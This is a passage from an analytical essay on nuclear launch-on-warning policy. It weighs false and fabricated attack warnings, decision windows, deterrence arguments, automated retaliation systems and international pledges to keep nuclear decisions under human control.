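Suppose officers take an average of 3 minutes to resolve an ordinary false alarm and 12 minutes to expose a fabrication. The earlier exponential formula gives the share of each type still unresolved after a given time. The last column shows how likely an unresolved alarm is to be true in a crisis where the daily chance of a fabrication is 1 in 1,000.

| Minutes since the alarm | Ordinary false alarms unresolved | Fabrications unresolved | Unresolved alarm is true |
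|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| 6 | 13.5% | 61% | 62% |
| 12 | 1.8% | 37% | 73% |
| 24 | 0.03% | 14% | 88% |

An American president would have "at most twelve minutes" to decide, according to a source that NTI quotes. In this example, twelve minutes is enough to clear up all but 1.8 percent of ordinary false alarms, but more than a third of the fabrications would remain. Getting fabrications down to 1.8 percent would take 48 minutes, longer than an intercontinental missile's flight.

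Cutting the window from 12 minutes to 6 would leave 12 more of every 100 ordinary false alarms and 24 more of every 100 fabrications unresolved. A leader who needed to be 91 percent sure would have to wait about 28 minutes in this example, and by then a real missile would be about to land.

The 12-minute average is the least certain input here. If officers exposed fabrications as quickly as ordinary false alarms, an alarm that survived 6 minutes would be 88 percent likely to be true instead of 62 percent. The exponential formula, already doubtful for ordinary alarms, may suit fabrications even less. If the only check that could expose a fabrication takes 20 minutes, officers learn nothing from the first 19, and an officer who grows more confident during that time is mistaken.

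Bruce Blair made a similar argument about launch on warning in 1993, writing that rapid reaction "cuts short the learning time needed to match perception with reality" (quoted in Cimbala and Lowther). When warning data is fabricated, more time helps officers learn only if they also have a source the fabricator has not corrupted.

### Why the best checks are slow

In 1980, officers quickly exposed a faulty chip by comparing displays, but someone carefully fabricating data would try to make the displays agree. Officers would then need other checks, which tend to take longer.

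One way to check warning data is to trace it back to its source, but this can take longer than a short decision window allows. NORAD needed three days to reproduce the fault of June 1980, and four months of tests did not establish the cause of the November 1979 alarm. Officers can reject a warning without a full explanation, but when all the displays agree, finding out where the data came from may be the only way to show that it is false.

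Another way to check a warning is to ask the country that seems to be attacking. Even if its leaders answer in time, a denial is weak evidence, because a real attacker would probably deny it too. An answer helps more if it includes something officers can verify, such as the time and place of a research launch.

The most reliable way to check a warning is to wait for the predicted impact, because the absence of explosions would expose even a perfect fabrication. But anyone who wants to launch on warning must decide before impact, so they cannot use this check.

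Time pressure also makes people worse at judging whether information is true. *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips, 2026) describes a two-week study in which 110 people received news headlines on their phones, some of which an AI model had altered to make them false. Participants sometimes had only 7 seconds to read a headline, but unlimited time to judge it. The limit raised accuracy ratings of false headlines by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale but did not significantly change ratings of true ones, so the gap between the two shrank by about a quarter.

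*Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports a similar experiment in which accuracy fell from 72.7 to 69.6 percent under time pressure. People became less able to tell true headlines from false ones, but their overall tendency to call headlines true did not change. The effects in both studies are small, and the participants were judging news headlines rather than missile warnings. Still, the results suggest that a short window can weaken officers' judgement as well as limit the checks they can make.

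### Timing chosen by an adversary

A fabricator who can wait must decide when to act. In *The rational timing of surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod considered resources such as double agents and cracked codes, which a state may lose by using them. Leaders must decide whether to risk such a resource now or save it for something more important. In *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), Axelrod and Iliev applied the same reasoning to secret ways into computer systems and found that the best time to use one depends partly on how much is at stake.

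A secret way to plant a false attack warning would be most dangerous in a crisis, when a warning from one kind of sensor might be enough, as Barrett and colleagues assume. RAND, an American research organisation, also notes that in a crisis leaders may be more inclined to launch on apparent signs of attack.

If a serious crisis occurs once in 50 years and lasts about three weeks, an accidental false warning has roughly a 1 in 850 chance of falling within one. A fabricator can wait for a crisis before introducing false data, so a model that treats the timing as random could greatly understate the danger.

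Waiting is risky, however, because the defender may find the intrusion or replace the equipment. If each year a fabricator has a 20 percent chance of losing access and a crisis has a 2 percent chance of starting, the chance that the crisis comes first is only about 9 percent. That favours fabricators who can keep their access for decades or help to cause a crisis themselves. Barrett and colleagues mention the possibility that terrorists could help to cause one.

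A crisis makes both real and fabricated attacks more likely, and leaders should take this into account when they judge an alarm. If noise is the only cause of false alarms, moving from calm to crisis raises the probability that a two-sensor alarm is true from 50 to 99 percent. But if the daily chance of a successful fabrication also rises a hundredfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the probability rises only from 33 to 49 percent.

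### If nobody can fake both sensors

The calculation so far assumes that someone can make satellites and radar both show a false attack. Possibly no one can, because the two false signals would have to match and the fabricator could not rehearse realistically. If the daily chance of success is 1 in 10 million, an alarm from both sensors during a crisis is still 99 percent likely to be real.

Experts disagree about how long this protection will last. Shaw and colleagues summarise the work of the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who expects AI to create a "deception-dominant" environment, in which planting false data is easier than detecting it. Other experts they interviewed expect more sensors and better sensor fusion to make warnings more reliable. Geist's view is a forecast, and for now the objection seems strong.

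It does not apply to context and intelligence, which are much easier to fake. As one of those experts put it, "You don't have to touch a system to attack it." Suppose the true daily chance of an attack is only 1 in 100,000, but leaders believe it is 1 in 100 because of forged orders and false reports. The next time sunlight on clouds fools the satellites, the leaders will think the alarm is 50 percent likely to be real, when the correct figure is 0.1 percent.

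Dual phenomenology, the rule that two different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack, would normally stop such an alarm. But if commanders relax the rule in a crisis, or let intelligence replace the second sensor as Blair described, false intelligence combined with an ordinary satellite error might be enough to cause a mistaken launch. This seems the most plausible way for fabrication to contribute to one, since the fabricator would not need access to any sensor.

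Radar would probably expose the satellite error once any real missiles should have come into view, but for an intercontinental attack that may take about 15 minutes. A leader who can wait that long has a good chance of learning that the alarm is false, while one who must decide after ten minutes may have little to go on except the satellite report and the false context.

False context can also produce real evidence. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how each side's fear of attack can grow because it knows the other side is also afraid. If a forged order leads one country to disperse its missiles, the other country's satellites will detect a real dispersal. Analysts who check the images will correctly find that they are authentic, and may never learn that a forgery caused the dispersal.

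Exposing the forgery may not undo its effect either. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026) reports three experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. The video made them more likely to think the person was guilty, even when they had been warned it was fake and said they believed the warning. A leader who learns that a foreign commander's threat was a deepfake might still be more suspicious of that commander than before.

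### How distrust affects both kinds of error

The crisis example also shows how much general distrust could mislead people about a true warning. Suppose the daily chance of a successful fabrication in a crisis is 1 in 100,000, but a leader believes it is 1 in 1,000. The leader will think a two-sensor alarm is 49 percent likely to be true when the correct figure is 98 percent. A leader who rides out the attack while preparing to retaliate has not dismissed the warning, but if officers lower in the chain of command drop it as a probable fake, they will miss a real attack.

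Extra checks can have the same effect. In the example, satellites and radar together miss about 2 percent of attacks. If officers also require another confirmation, which would arrive before the deadline in only 90 percent of real attacks, they will fail to confirm about 12 percent of attacks in time.

The deepfake experiments offer some evidence of this kind of general doubt. A generic warning that deepfakes exist reduced how guilty people thought the person was, but did not make them more likely to recognise that the video was fake. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* also found that a warning label did not help people see a fake video's flaws for themselves, and suggests that successful warnings may depend on trust in an outside authority. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026), a study of videos that appeared to come from a witness,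 a warning reduced the video's perceived reliability most when the witness seemed highly credible. Nobody has tested whether warning crews react in the same way. If they do, general talk of fakes could most weaken their confidence in the sources they have the best reason to trust.

Distrust of reassuring evidence can also make a false alarm harder to dismiss. In the crisis example, when satellites report an attack but radar detects nothing where missiles should be visible, the probability of an attack falls to 0.1 percent. If officers believe that a real attacker would have a 50 percent chance of blinding the radar without their noticing, the same radar result leaves the probability at about 5 percent. That is still far too low to justify a launch, but it could keep commanders from dismissing the alarm and lead them to put forces on alert.

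Cimbala and Lowther expect less time and false data together to increase both undetected attacks and false alarms. The example supports them and shows why commanders cannot solve the problem by changing how many sensors must report an attack. If commanders suspect that an enemy has silenced the radar and rely on the satellites alone, only 9 percent of the alarms they act on in a crisis will be true. If they keep requiring reports from both the radar and the satellites, an enemy who has silenced the radar can hide an entire attack.

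An enemy might benefit even from a fabrication that officers catch. It could create the confusion that worried Hart and Goldwater in 1980 by planting a crude fake shortly before launching real missiles. Officers might then spend the first few minutes of the attack looking for another intruder.

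## The argument for launching on warning

A country that waits for the first explosion before retaliating is very unlikely to start a war over a false track on a screen. The United States has nevertheless planned for an earlier launch since October 1979, when its nuclear war plan gained an option to fire the land-based missiles while an attack was still on its way. Declassified records collected by the National Security Archive (2019) show officials arguing about the idea for two decades before that. The case for the option has four premises and a conclusion:

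1. If leaders wait, an attack could destroy the land-based missiles or the command system.
2. That loss would leave too little for adequate retaliation.
3. An enemy who knew this would be tempted to strike first.
4. Leaders can trust the warning in the time they have.
5. A country should therefore keep the option of launching on warning.

The conclusion is only about keeping an option. Some of its best-known defenders did not want anyone to plan on using it.

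### Whether the missiles would survive

American land-based missiles, called Minuteman, sit in hardened silos that only a very close hit can destroy. During the 1970s Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to threaten the silos. Launching on warning would remove this problem if it worked. Analysts at the defence company McDonnell Douglas said Soviet accuracy would not matter "because the Minuteman silos will be empty".

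In 1968, planners at SAC, the bomber and missile headquarters, also worried that Soviet submarines might explode warheads above the missile fields to stop American missiles from taking off. A missile could then survive but be unable to launch. The planners called launching on warning "the best military answer" to this "pindown" attack, though they thought it politically unacceptable.

Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of MIT tested the fear of losing the silos in War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* by simulating Russian attacks on the 400 American silos, running each of four attack sizes 10,000 times. An attack with one warhead per silo left 205 missiles, give or take 9. When Russia fired every ballistic missile it had deployed, which put three or four warheads on each silo, 102 survived, give or take 9. The simulation favoured the attacker by assuming that no Russian missile failed and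 no explosion disabled another incoming warhead.

The figures depend on the Russian arsenal. One warhead per silo left 205 missiles, so the largest attack would have left about 40 if every warhead had the same independent chance of destroying its silo. It left 102, so the additional warheads must have been much less effective than the first 400, presumably because the smaller attack had already used Russia's best weapons. Better Russian missiles could therefore leave considerably fewer surviving missiles. The margin of 9 presumably reflects only chance within the simulation, not uncertainty about Russian accuracy or the strength of the silos.

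The simulation also counts surviving missiles but does not model whether a pindown attack would keep them in the ground. An attacker would have to keep exploding warheads overhead for as long as it wanted to hold them there, so pindown looks more like a way to delay retaliation than to prevent it.

### Whether the survivors would be enough

The United States would also have about 1,000 warheads deployed on submarine missiles, and hundreds more for bombers. Defenders of launching on warning had to explain why retaliation with those weapons would still be inadequate.

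The best-known argument for launching on warning came from Paul Nitze, a veteran American official and arms negotiator. It became known as *The Nitze Scenario*, which is also the title of a chapter in the book *America's Cold Warrior*. In this scenario, the Soviet Union first attacks American nuclear forces. The president still has submarines, but their missiles at the time were accurate enough to destroy only cities, not silos. If the president uses them, the Soviet Union will destroy American cities with its remaining missiles, so the president gives in.

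The physicist Richard Garwin, a government science adviser, answered much the same argument from Richard Perle, then a Senate aide, in a 1973 debate. He describes his reply in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin, 1987* (1987). Garwin asked Perle to suppose that the Minuteman missiles were magically indestructible. The Soviet leader could still threaten American cities in the same way, and a president who would surrender after losing the missiles would also surrender if they survived. Garwin thought a president would not surrender in either case. His reply is persuasive because it shows that the scenario depends on the president's nerve, which launching the missiles early would not change.

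Montoya and Kemp list 126 Russian missile silos and 12 bases for mobile missiles, bombers and submarines. Assigning two warheads to each silo and four to each base would use 300 of the 400 American silo missiles, leaving 100 for targets such as leadership and industry. After an all-out Russian attack, the Russian silos would be empty and most of the 300 warheads would have nothing useful to hit. The 102 surviving American missiles could cover the other targets about as well as the 100 originally left for them.

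That match holds only if Russia fires everything. An attack with one warhead per silo would use about 400 of the nearly 1,400 warheads in the largest attack. The United States would then have 205 silo missiles for a target list requiring 400, and would not know which Russian silos were still full. Submarines and bombers would have to make up the difference.

But a faster launch might not hit more useful targets. Colonel Odom, the White House aide who took part in the conference on the Oregon false alarm, complained in autumn 1979 that the new option aimed at "empty Soviet silos" and some conventional targets. Garwin doubted that any retaliation could disarm the Soviet Union, because the Soviets would keep their remaining missiles ready to launch on warning after striking first.

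### The danger of losing command

An attacker would need far fewer weapons to kill the people who can order retaliation than to destroy the forces that would carry it out. In *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*, Wright and Fetter (2026) find an attack that destroyed a large fraction of American nuclear forces "extremely difficult to imagine". But they list only five top-priority command targets, including the White House, the Pentagon and Strategic Command's base in Nebraska. Five warheads might be enough, or ten to allow for failures. The submarines could then survive with nobody left to authorise their use.

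One type of nuclear weapon goes into orbit and comes down before completing a circuit. If an attacker disguised it as a satellite launch, the first clear warning would be the rocket burn that brought the warheads down. The warheads would land 8 to 9 minutes later, or about 4 minutes later if the attacker used two launches several hours apart.

This is the most serious reason for wanting speed, but launching on warning is a poor remedy because the attack that most endangers the command system leaves the least time to launch. Wright and Fetter write that current American doctrine allows a launch on warning only after both satellites and radars have detected the attack. With 4 to 9 minutes, officials might not manage to hold a conference. A 1981 Pentagon study found that "no combination of systems and procedure was fast enough" against an attack by submarine missiles, which could hit the command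 system 3.5 minutes after the first one left the water.

The option to launch on warning is more useful against intercontinental missiles, which may leave 20 minutes between the first alert to the president and the first explosion. But the president or a successor could use the same minutes to reach an aircraft or a bunker. Wright and Fetter would prefer to convince an enemy that someone with launch authority will survive. A Pentagon study in 1978 found that confidence in launching under attack would require a "properly briefed and survivable figure" to take over if communications with the president failed. With such a person, the country would have much less need to launch before the attack landed.

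The attacker would also be taking an enormous risk. Countries usually announce space launches two or three days ahead, the warheads might need flight tests that the United States would notice, and a successor might already be somewhere safe. Wright and Fetter expect an attempt only if an enemy already believed that an American nuclear strike was likely. Signs that the United States was preparing to launch quickly might also frighten such an enemy.

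### Deterrence through uncertainty

Many supporters valued the option mainly for its effect on Soviet planners. Harold Brown, later President Carter's defence secretary, wrote in 1970 that the ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make an attack on the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. *The U.S. ICBM Force* (Builder, Kephart and Laupa, 1975), a RAND report for the Air Force, recommended developing the ability to launch after assessing an attack "so that no adversary would dare assume" it could catch the missiles on the ground. According to the National Security Archive, the report also opposed announcing such a policy, and did not treat the survival of the land-based missiles as important enough to require a decision to launch under attack.

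The National Security Council (1975) discussed launching on warning that December. President Ford's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said it was not "to our disadvantage if we appear irrational to the Soviets". In a later directive, President Reagan ruled out relying on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but he wanted Soviet planners to feel "strong uncertainty as to how we might actually respond".

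A rough calculation shows how much uncertainty about a launch on warning could add to deterrence. Suppose an attacker sees a 30 percent chance that the United States will launch on warning. Using the lower survival estimate, the attacker should expect 0.3 × 400 + 0.7 × 102, or about 191 silo missiles in retaliation instead of 102. If 1,000 submarine warheads also survive, total retaliation rises by only 8 percent. If half of those are lost in port, it rises by 15 percent. An attacker willing to face about 600 nuclear warheads is unlikely to be deterred by 90 more.

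This kind of deterrence depends on what the enemy believes the country would do. A president could therefore keep the ability to launch on warning but privately resolve never to use it, which would reduce the danger of a mistaken launch while leaving the enemy uncertain.

In the early 1970s, two American officials saw a problem with leaving the Soviet Union unsure whether the United States would launch on warning. Gerard Smith, the chief American arms negotiator, accepted that Soviet uncertainty might have "some deterrent value" but thought a mistaken Soviet view of American policy would bring more risk than benefit. K. Wayne Smith, a White House analyst, warned that launch on warning could encourage one side or the other to act hastily in a crisis.

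#### Garwin and Iklé

Garwin was the option's most careful defender. He called it "very valuable" as a "last ditch capability" in case submarines suddenly became vulnerable or Soviet missiles proved more accurate than expected. But in the same interview he said that "one should not plan to rely on launch under attack", and that it would be better to have forces that did not need it. He also hoped the Soviet Union had the same option, because without it Soviet leaders might feel they had to strike first.

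Fred Iklé, who ran the US arms control agency under Ford, argued against launch on warning at the 1975 meeting, calling it "accident prone" and "dangerous". Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, replied that command arrangements could prevent any launch without presidential authority. Kissinger's answer addresses a launch by a rogue officer, but not one ordered by a president who believes a false warning. In June 1980, three weeks after the chip failure at NORAD, Iklé criticized the idea again in a Washington Post article on the growing risk of accidental war. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), Iklé could find no satisfactory explanation for why the Cold War had passed without a nuclear catastrophe.

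Garwin was mostly discussing what an enemy should believe, while Iklé was mostly discussing what might happen at home. Garwin's position is stronger if a government can keep the option without coming to rely on it, but the record gives some reason to doubt that it can. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, years before the option entered the war plan. The 1979 version used only land-based missiles, but planners added bombers and submarines during the 1980s.

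The other insider critics were not all doves. Nitze, whose scenario supplied much of the case for launch on warning, thought it would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis but feared that the United States might be forced into it. According to a witness, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told an Air Force general in the early 1960s that the country would never launch on warning while McNamara was in office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles. Three former heads of Strategic Command have since called for an end to the policy. George W. Bush, as a candidate, and Barack Obama also criticised it, but neither changed it as president.

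### Whether leaders can trust the warning

Supporters answered the fear of false alarms by arguing that the sensors were reliable. The McDonnell Douglas analysts saw only an "infinitesimal" chance that two systems measuring different phenomena would produce matching false alarms. In the early 1970s Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official, expected new radars to provide "absolute certainty" about the size and direction of an attack. The government's 2002 and 2022 reviews of nuclear policy use nearly the same language to stress "rigorous" safeguards against an accidental launch.

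Other officials had much less confidence. A White House paper from early in the Nixon administration reported that half of the initial warnings from one type of radar were false. In 1970 a Pentagon advisory panel thought that perhaps no president could be sure of an attack without confirmed nuclear explosions. Odom judged in 1979 that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that the silos were under attack. A few weeks later, satellites and radars helped show that the attack on NORAD's screens was simulated. The sensors were good enough to rule out an attack that day, but ruling out an attack is easier than confirming a real one.

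Montoya and Kemp add that satellites and radars cannot show whether an incoming missile carries an armed nuclear warhead, or whether anyone meant to launch it. In January 1984 a computer fault in a Minuteman missile made it appear to be starting its own launch sequence, and security forces parked a truck on the silo lid. The officer in charge later denied there had been any real risk. If a Russian missile did launch by accident, American satellites and radars would both correctly detect it. But one missile could not destroy 400 silos, so a president would have little reason to respond before it landed. The objection would be more serious if an accident or an unauthorised order launched a whole group of missiles.

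### When the option changes the outcome

Montoya and Kemp's most important claim is that the option to launch on warning makes American nuclear use more likely only when the alarm is false, because the United States would retaliate against a real attack anyway.

| | The president launches on warning | The president waits |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm is true | Retaliation with up to 400 silo missiles, plus submarines and bombers | Retaliation with about 100 to 200 silo missiles, plus surviving submarines and bombers |
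| The alarm is false | Nuclear war begins | No nuclear war |

Defenders of launching on warning can fairly reply that retaliation after a real attack is not certain. If there were a 20 percent chance that nobody with the authority to order it would survive, launching on warning could make a large difference. But the fastest attacks on the command system might leave no time to launch, and slower ones would give leaders time to escape.

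The second reply, which is sound in principle, is that the table begins after the alarm and so leaves out attacks that the option prevents. If a mistaken launch and a real first strike would be about equally disastrous, the option is worthwhile only if it prevents more first strikes than it causes mistaken launches. With a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of a mistaken launch, it would have to prevent, on average, more than one first strike every 1,000 years that the submarines and surviving silo missiles would not have prevented anyway. Nobody can measure either rate, but it is hard to see why the silos would be the main thing deterring an attacker when American submarines are at sea.

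The United States government now accepts part of this reasoning. Its 2022 nuclear policy review said that the country "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy to ensure a credible response", but the government kept the capability to launch under attack.

Supporters also argue that new technology could make submarines easier to find. Montoya and Kemp see no evidence of this and say the country could reinstate the policy if necessary. Reinstating it would be easy if submarines gradually became easier to find. But Garwin worried about a sudden, unexpected change, and a military that had dismantled its procedures might not be able to restore them during a crisis.

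### Why Russia and China may reason differently

The argument is stronger for a country that stands to lose more of its force by waiting. Russia keeps much of its force on land, and by Montoya and Kemp's count, an attacker could cover its silos and bases with 300 warheads. Mobile missiles and submarines could survive if they were already in the field or at sea, but a surprise attack might catch many of them at their bases.

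Soviet planners relied on strength as well as speed, building some of their missiles to withstand nearby nuclear explosions. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, told the National Security Archive that Soviet missiles could launch within three minutes of surviving a strike. He has argued that the Soviet Union did not have a launch-on-warning posture, while Blair argued that this posture became central as Soviet warning systems improved. Vladimir Putin's remarks in October 2018 strongly suggest that Russia has a launch-on-warning posture now.

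American safety depends partly on how secure Russian leaders feel. More accurate American missiles might strengthen deterrence, but they could also give Russia a reason to launch on weaker evidence.

China has long had a small nuclear force, so each missile it loses matters more. A 2015 Chinese defence white paper prioritised early warning and rapid response, partly so that the country's forces could survive an attack. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) puts China's stockpile at roughly 600 warheads, on course for about 1,500 by 2035. An attack that destroyed 80 percent of the warheads would leave 120 from a stockpile of 600 and 300 from one of 1,500. Expansion could therefore weaken China's case for launching on warning just as it is acquiring the sensors to do so.

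Warning would not protect China against every kind of attack. Cruise missiles and stealth bombers give off much less heat than a ballistic missile, and many can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons. Richter and Tom conclude that China probably wants to detect them to shoot them down rather than to launch nuclear retaliation. China therefore needs some forces that can survive an attack without usable warning, and those forces would also make it safer to wait when a warning comes.

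### Automated retaliation

A country could also deal with a short decision window by arranging for retaliation to go ahead after its leaders are dead. The Soviet Union built a system for this, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand", which Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe in *Out of the Loop*. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and could not communicate with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

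Perimeter was only partly automatic, and in this account it did not launch on warning. A leader who trusted it could wait out a doubtful alarm, knowing that an attack on Moscow would not prevent retaliation. Faking the conditions for a launch would require imitating explosions on the ground and cutting the link to the leadership, which is probably harder than putting false tracks on a screen. The system could still have led to a mistaken launch if a nuclear accident had coincided with a communications failure, and the last safeguard was an officer in a bunker with little information.

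Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States may need an automated response system based on AI, because newer weapons leave so little time to respond. If such a system acted on warning data instead of waiting for an explosion, it would replace the human judgement that Stanislav Petrov exercised in 1983. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), recall that Petrov's computer reported the strike with the "highest" confidence while a siren sounded and a red screen flashed "launch", and they warn that such alerts can worsen automation bias. An automated launcher would have had no basis for discounting the alerts Petrov received.

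In 2021, an expert writing in the Chinese military's newspaper cited false alarms from 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to automate retaliation. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to automate it.

#### Experiments on automated threats

Automation might also attract a government that wanted to make nuclear threats. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out could be suicidal, but a computer would carry it out anyway. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030 and had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. They first read a vague warning and later an explicit nuclear threat that either Putin or an AI system would carry out.

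The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. The share who thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 percent after the vague warning to 56 percent after an explicit threat. Support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 percent. Participants who read about the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and the chance of accidental use about 13 points higher, than those told that Putin would decide.

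In February 2024 the researchers repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people after removing a sentence that said a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment, in October 2024, had 117 members of Parliament, who each read all three versions.

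| Average response from MPs | Vague warning | Explicit threat, Putin decides | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Willingness to back down, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation did not significantly change how likely the MPs thought nuclear use or an accident was, but it made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain about a computer, or may have thought backing down from one would be easier to explain.

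Their 2026 article says that automated threats "were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down". The evidence for an effect of automation itself is more mixed than the evidence for explicit threats in general. The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat but did not find it more credible, while the second public sample found it more credible but did not become significantly more willing to back down. The participants were also answering a survey with no lives at stake.

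The experiments provide little evidence about Perimeter, because the imaginary AI system in them automated launch on warning. It was meant to protect an invasion and would fire as soon as sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. If such threats work even slightly, a government might be tempted to build the kind of system that is easiest to set off with false data.

### What fabricated data does to the case for trust

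The McDonnell Douglas analysts called the chance of matching errors "infinitesimal" because they were thinking of accidents. If warning data can be fabricated, anyone who trusts a confirmed warning must also assume that no enemy can deceive both satellites and radars, and testing the sensors cannot show that this is true.

A fabricator may not need to deceive the warning satellites or the radars. China and Russia together launched 110 space rockets in 2025, about two a week. American officers normally identify these as satellite launches by the site, the type of rocket, its path and the advance notice. If forged intelligence convinced them that one carried nuclear warheads, the warning satellites and radars would correctly detect a rocket heading into an orbit that passed over the United States, and only the claim about its payload would be false.

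The option to launch on warning also gives a fabricated attack much of its power. A third party could use false missile tracks to start a war between two countries only if one of them might launch before anything exploded. Against a country that was certain to wait, the same deception could still cause panic or a dangerous alert, but it would be exposed when the predicted impacts did not happen.

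Fabricated warning data weakens the argument from deterrence much less. An enemy planning a real attack still has to worry that the silos will be empty when its missiles arrive, even if the defender's data is unreliable. The defender's president, however, has to use that data to decide whether there is an attack at all. This favours Garwin's version of the argument, in which the enemy must allow for a launch on warning but the president does not plan to order one.

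## Proposals to slow the human decision

A president who keeps the option to launch on warning but plans not to use it still has to stick to that plan with a general on the telephone and minutes left. Several proposals call for deliberate delay, meaning a rule, procedure or physical measure that makes a launch decision slower than it could be. Governments have agreed only to pledges about who makes the decision, and none of these guarantees that person time to make it.

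### What the human-control pledges cover

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that the United States and China would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain have gone further and promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which would include interpreting a warning. UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quotes both statements.

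Similarly, the U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. A positive action is something a person must do before a launch can go ahead. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a stricter rule, which would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The ban would not cover choosing nuclear targets, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The stricter rule was not yet law in mid-October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares a defence bill that the full House had passed with a Senate version that only the committee had approved.

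The military is meanwhile adopting AI faster. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered it to do so in a June 2026 memorandum that also requires the systems to be controllable. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in March that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission.

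Resolution 80/23 comes closest to addressing time. Its preamble expresses concern that AI could lead to "shortened action and response windows", but the resolution asks states only for human control and oversight and sets no minimum time for a decision. A General Assembly committee approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. When the full Assembly adopted it that December, every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted no, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026).

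Diplomats tried again in spring 2026, at the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) describes unusually broad support for a sentence on human control of NC3. Russia called the sentence unnecessary, and it was removed from the draft. The paper concludes that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the issue as a bargaining chip. That goes beyond its evidence, since Russia is the only state it names as objecting and four others had already made their own pledges. The sentence would have had little effect in any case, because the conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes this largely to a dispute over Iran. The next review conference is in 2031.

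In December 2026, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for keeping those weapons under human control, as Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* reports. No nuclear-armed country attended their meeting.

These pledges are useful because they rule out an automated launcher, which would leave no time for doubt. But people had full control of the weapons during the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, so the pledges would have been met each time. A president who had two minutes to read an AI-generated assessment and then ordered a launch would also comply. An officer who accepted a computer's conclusion in a second could meet even the broader French and British promise. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* asks what meaningful human control would be if AI had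 shortened the timeline so much that people had to rely on AI to keep up.

### Which minutes bring evidence

Extra time helps a leader judge a warning if new evidence arrives that would look different in a real attack and a false one. Otherwise the leader faces the same decision later with the same evidence. The table gives an approximate timeline of an apparent intercontinental missile attack in which someone has planted false satellite data.

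| Minutes after the apparent launch | What officers can learn | Could the fabricator control it? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | Satellite alert and the crew's check | Yes |
| 6 to 15 | Answers from sensor sites and other command posts | Partly |
| About 15 | Whether radar detects the missiles | Only by deceiving the radar too |
| 25 to 28 | Nothing new, but the last chance to launch silo missiles | |
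| 30 | Whether anything explodes | No |
| Hours or days | Where the false data came from | Probably not |

Five extra minutes can therefore help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what evidence arrives in that time. Delaying a decision from minute 8 to minute 13 allows a few more telephone calls, while a delay from minute 13 to minute 18 allows the satellite warning to be checked against radar. If the fabricator has also faked the radar data, the next ten minutes may add nothing, and the warning will be exposed as false only when no missiles arrive.

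A delay that brings no new evidence may still help a little. In the experiments with news headlines, people were slightly better at telling true headlines from false ones without time pressure. A president with more time might also think of a question that nobody had asked.

### Seven proposals and five tests

The table judges seven proposals by the same five tests. The irreversible step is the launch of a missile.

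| Proposal | Adds time before the irreversible step? | Exposes fabrication as well as noise? | Makes a first strike more attractive? | Can others verify it? | Would it survive a crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No launch before a confirmed detonation | Yes, until impact | Yes, unless someone sets off a real bomb | Somewhat, if most forces are in silos | No | Only if the leader sticks to it |
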